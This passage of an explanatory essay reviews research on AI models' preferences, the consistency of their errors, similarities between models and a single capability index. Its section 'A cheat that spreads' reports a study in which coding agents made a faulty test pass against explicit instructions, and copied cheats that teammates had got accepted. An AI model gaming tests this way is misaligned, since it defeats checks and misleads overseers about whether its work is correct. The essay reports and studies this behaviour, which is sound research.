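| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41% | 59% |

The test is strict, since a single dip in a sequence's six steps makes the whole sequence fail. If each step went the right way 92% of the time, independently of the others, only about 60% of sequences would pass. So a model's choices can follow a ranking quite closely and still fail. Ajayi and colleagues found that an outcome's place in the sequence predicted well the choices they had held back for testing.

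All of these studies asked models what they preferred. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) instead made 20 models start the task they chose. More capable models again had fewer circular preferences among questions to answer, with a correlation of −0.67. However, some weak models chose mostly by whether an option came first or second, which by itself produces circular preferences. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and −0.25 for work tasks, such as those of an estate agent. The correlation for work tasks was too weak to distinguish from chance.

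Even an orderly set of preferences may have little influence on a model's work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes. The utilities predicted 94% of the choices on pairs held back from the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals and other texts for a competition, and were promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won. Other models judged the texts without knowing what had been promised. Texts written for a high-ranked outcome beat texts written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Urging the models to do well raised their win rate to 76.8%, so they could have written better texts for the outcomes they preferred.

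### How both findings can hold

A model's errors can become less consistent while its behaviour as a whole becomes easier to predict. Suppose an old model fails 40% of questions, always the same ones, while a new model fails 5% of the time at random. Incoherence, as *The Hot Mess of AI* measures it, rises from 0 to 0.95, although the new model makes only an eighth as many errors. The new model is easier to predict on a question we haven't seen either model attempt, since recording whether it was right takes 0.29 bits on average, compared with 0.97 for the old model. But it is harder to predict on a question we have seen both models attempt, because its results still vary. Recording 30 attempts at the same question takes 8.6 bits on average for the new model and still only 0.97 for the old one, whose results are all the same.

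The studies also measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to answer with a single letter and combined many answers to each question, which removes much of the scatter that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. Scattered errors were most common when a model reasoned or acted for a long time. So a model could have steady average preferences between short descriptions and still make unpredictable errors during a long programming task.

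But more reasoning doesn't always make behaviour less orderly. It made preferences more orderly in the GPT-5.4 family, and Hägele and colleagues found that a larger reasoning budget usually made models' errors slightly more consistent. Errors were more scattered when an attempt happened to run longer than usual for a given question, perhaps because the model had got lost.

### Do different models behave alike?

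If capable models came to resemble each other, people could write one summary for many of them. There is some evidence that they do. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities became more similar as the models became more capable. The 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested also had similar tastes. They liked explaining concepts and disliked recommending products, and the typical correlation between two models' rankings of question types was 0.79. When told to write about anything they wanted, they produced 400 essays. Another model labelled 84% of the essays "contemplative", and the most common topic was memory.

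*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) argued that language models give strikingly uniform answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, it reported that different models' metaphors about time fell into just two groups. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined this example with several methods, none of which showed two groups. It also found the original standard of comparison too easy. The earlier paper had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, but any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Some extra similarity remained after the later paper allowed for this, and it leaves open whether the hivemind is real.

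Different models may also make the same mistakes. Hägele and colleagues cite work from 2025, including *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, as evidence that the errors of larger and more capable models are highly aligned. If a question has one right and three wrong answers, and two models both get it wrong independently and at random, they will pick the same wrong answer a third of the time. Agreement well above that suggests a common cause. Each model's errors could still be scattered, because two models could both switch between the same two answers.

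Capable models may behave alike for reasons other than their intelligence. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models' utilities converge because developers train them on much of the same text. Jiang and colleagues blame later training that rewards answers most people approve of. Wang and colleagues found that strong models' preferences among work tasks resembled those of other strong models, and weak models' preferences resembled those of other weak ones. This could mean that certain preferences come with capability, or only that developers trained the stronger models in similar ways. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare equally capable models trained on very different data. Until then, a summary that fits all of today's language models may not fit a capable system trained differently.

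The models also behaved less alike when they could do more than write. Wang and colleagues gave them free time with a web browser and a computer to program. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, GPT-5.4 read astronomy news, and weaker models often got confused by the tools and stopped early.

### A cheat that spreads

The models discussed so far each worked alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when AI agents can see each other's work. His 17 experiments used more recent models and about 20,000 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions prohibited writing code just to get past a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task.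 An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of everyone's previous attempts, each marked "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These agents all used the same OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid later varied the number of accepted cheats in the file and the model:

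| Model | No cheat in the file | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% is much higher than the rate for agents working alone, probably because of the statement that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. In a separate experiment, adding that statement alone made 30 of 68 lone agents cheat. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

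"It rarely cheats" is therefore an accurate summary of gpt-5.6-luna when it works alone, but a very poor one when it works in a team that has accepted a cheat. A slightly longer summary that mentions what the agent has seen covers both cases. Suppose half the agents see an accepted cheat and half see only honest work. An observer who can't tell the two groups apart needs a full bit per agent to record whether it cheats, while one who knows what each agent has seen needs only 0.28 bits. So the agents are quite predictable to someone who knows their surroundings. Simon made a similar point about the ant, whose path is easy to describe to somebody with a map of the beach.

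Vaid's result also makes scattered errors less reassuring, because misbehaviour that looks like random error in one setting can become systematic in another. If we assume the same rates on every problem, the cheating of agents working alone has an incoherence of 0.93, because it is rare and unpredictable. When agents running the same model can see an accepted cheat, the incoherence falls to 0.06, because nearly every agent does the same wrong thing. A test on single agents wouldn't reveal this change.

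The exact form of the simple rule is harder to identify. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, much as people break rules more readily after seeing others get away with it. Agents copied the same cheat less often when the file marked it as rejected or included a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance. But the note only reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Vaid therefore also considers another explanation, that the file simply shows agents a method that works.

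Honest teammates could prevent most of the cheating from spreading if they spoke up early. With one cheater and an unmarked record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 after one warning in the team's chat and to 2 after two warnings. When the cheat had already been accepted in the record, 82% still cheated after a warning.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A rule about neighbours may therefore describe a large group of agents better than a description of any one agent's character. But when Vaid ran the networks on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The rule evidently depends on the problem as well as the model, and nobody yet knows which features of a problem matter. The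 experiments also cover only programming tasks with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

### One number for capability

Capability is much easier to summarise than behaviour. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a single number for each model predicts most of its scores. The research group Epoch AI uses this to combine many benchmarks into one index. In the method that Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2025, a model's predicted score on a benchmark is

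S(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and S is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With 20 models and 40 benchmarks, 100 fitted numbers stand in for 800 scores.

Such a number gives some information about behaviour. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a similar index accounted for a little under half of the variation in how often models' preferences among questions formed cycles. More capable models also avoided tedious work more strongly, compared with creative work of the same length. But the index can't show what a particular model will choose to do. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 57, but GPT-5.4 spent its free time on astronomy news and Gemini 3.1 Pro spent its on mathematical patterns.
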